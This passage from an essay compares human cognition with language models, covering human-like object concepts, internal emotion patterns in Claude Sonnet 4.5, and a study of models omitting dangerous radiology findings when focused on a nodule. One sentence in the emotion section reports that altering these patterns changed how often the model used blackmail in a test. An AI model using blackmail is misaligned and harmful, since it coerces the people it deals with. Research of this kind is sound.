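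Human-like concepts are harder to separate from imitation. Changde Du and colleagues asked ChatGPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro Vision which of three objects was the odd one out (*Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, *Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2025). From 4.7 million such choices among 1,854 objects, they derived 66 dimensions that accounted for the answers. Many were easy to interpret and resembled the dimensions behind people's choices. But these dimensions summarise behaviour, and a system that stored objects quite differently could give the same answers. The models also learned from text in which people constantly sort things into animals, foods and tools.

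In 2026, Anthropic's *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* examined the inside of a model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. It found internal patterns for particular emotions. Changing them altered the model's behaviour, including how often it used blackmail in a test, so the patterns do more than label emotional words. They mostly follow the emotion relevant to the text at that point, which a system would need to track to predict what characters will say. None of this requires the interrupts that Sloman linked to emotion, and human writing is the obvious source of the concepts.

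Text shows the results of planning and intermediate steps more than it shows the process itself. So until someone builds a capable model that has never learned from human data, planning and intermediate steps are better evidence than concepts and emotions that the task itself pushes models toward human-like structure.

### Overlooking things without a narrow channel of attention

People who concentrate on one thing can miss another in plain sight, which psychologists call inattentional blindness. In one experiment, many people counting basketball passes didn't notice someone in a gorilla suit. In a later version, 83% of radiologists searching scans for lung nodules missed a picture of a gorilla.

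Shin (2026), in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, looked for something similar in AI systems. Each of 64 written radiology cases described a lung nodule and a second, dangerous finding, such as a collapsed lung under pressure. The models mentioned the second finding almost every time when told to report everything important, but often left it out when told to give a detailed work-up of the nodule.

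| Model | Mentioned the dangerous finding when focused on the nodule |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 48% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 53% |

The effect also appeared with images. Shin added a yellow star or a faint disc to pictures of the chest and asked the models to count the ribs. GPT-4o never mentioned the star while counting, but nearly always did when asked to describe everything in the picture.

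Shin points out that transformers don't have the limited capacity for attention that people have, so the resemblance probably has a different cause. The instruction seems to narrow what a model reports, whereas in people it narrows what they notice. The size of the effect also varied greatly across the seven models in the full study, and one leading model showed little of it. If the architecture made models overlook things, all seven should have done so to a similar degree.

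One objection is that a model which discusses only the nodule is following its instructions. Shin answers that people miss the gorilla because of their instructions too. That is true, but a person who missed the gorilla is usually surprised to learn about it, while a model may have registered the collapsed lung and left it out. The experiment measures only what models report, so it can't show whether a model missed a finding or left it out. Researchers could find out by checking whether the finding is present in the model's internal activity while it writes about the nodule. They could also ask the model afterwards, because it can reread the case, unlike a person who can't watch the gorilla again. In a test of 24 cases, Shin followed the first report with a separate open-ended check, which recovered every finding the first report had omitted.
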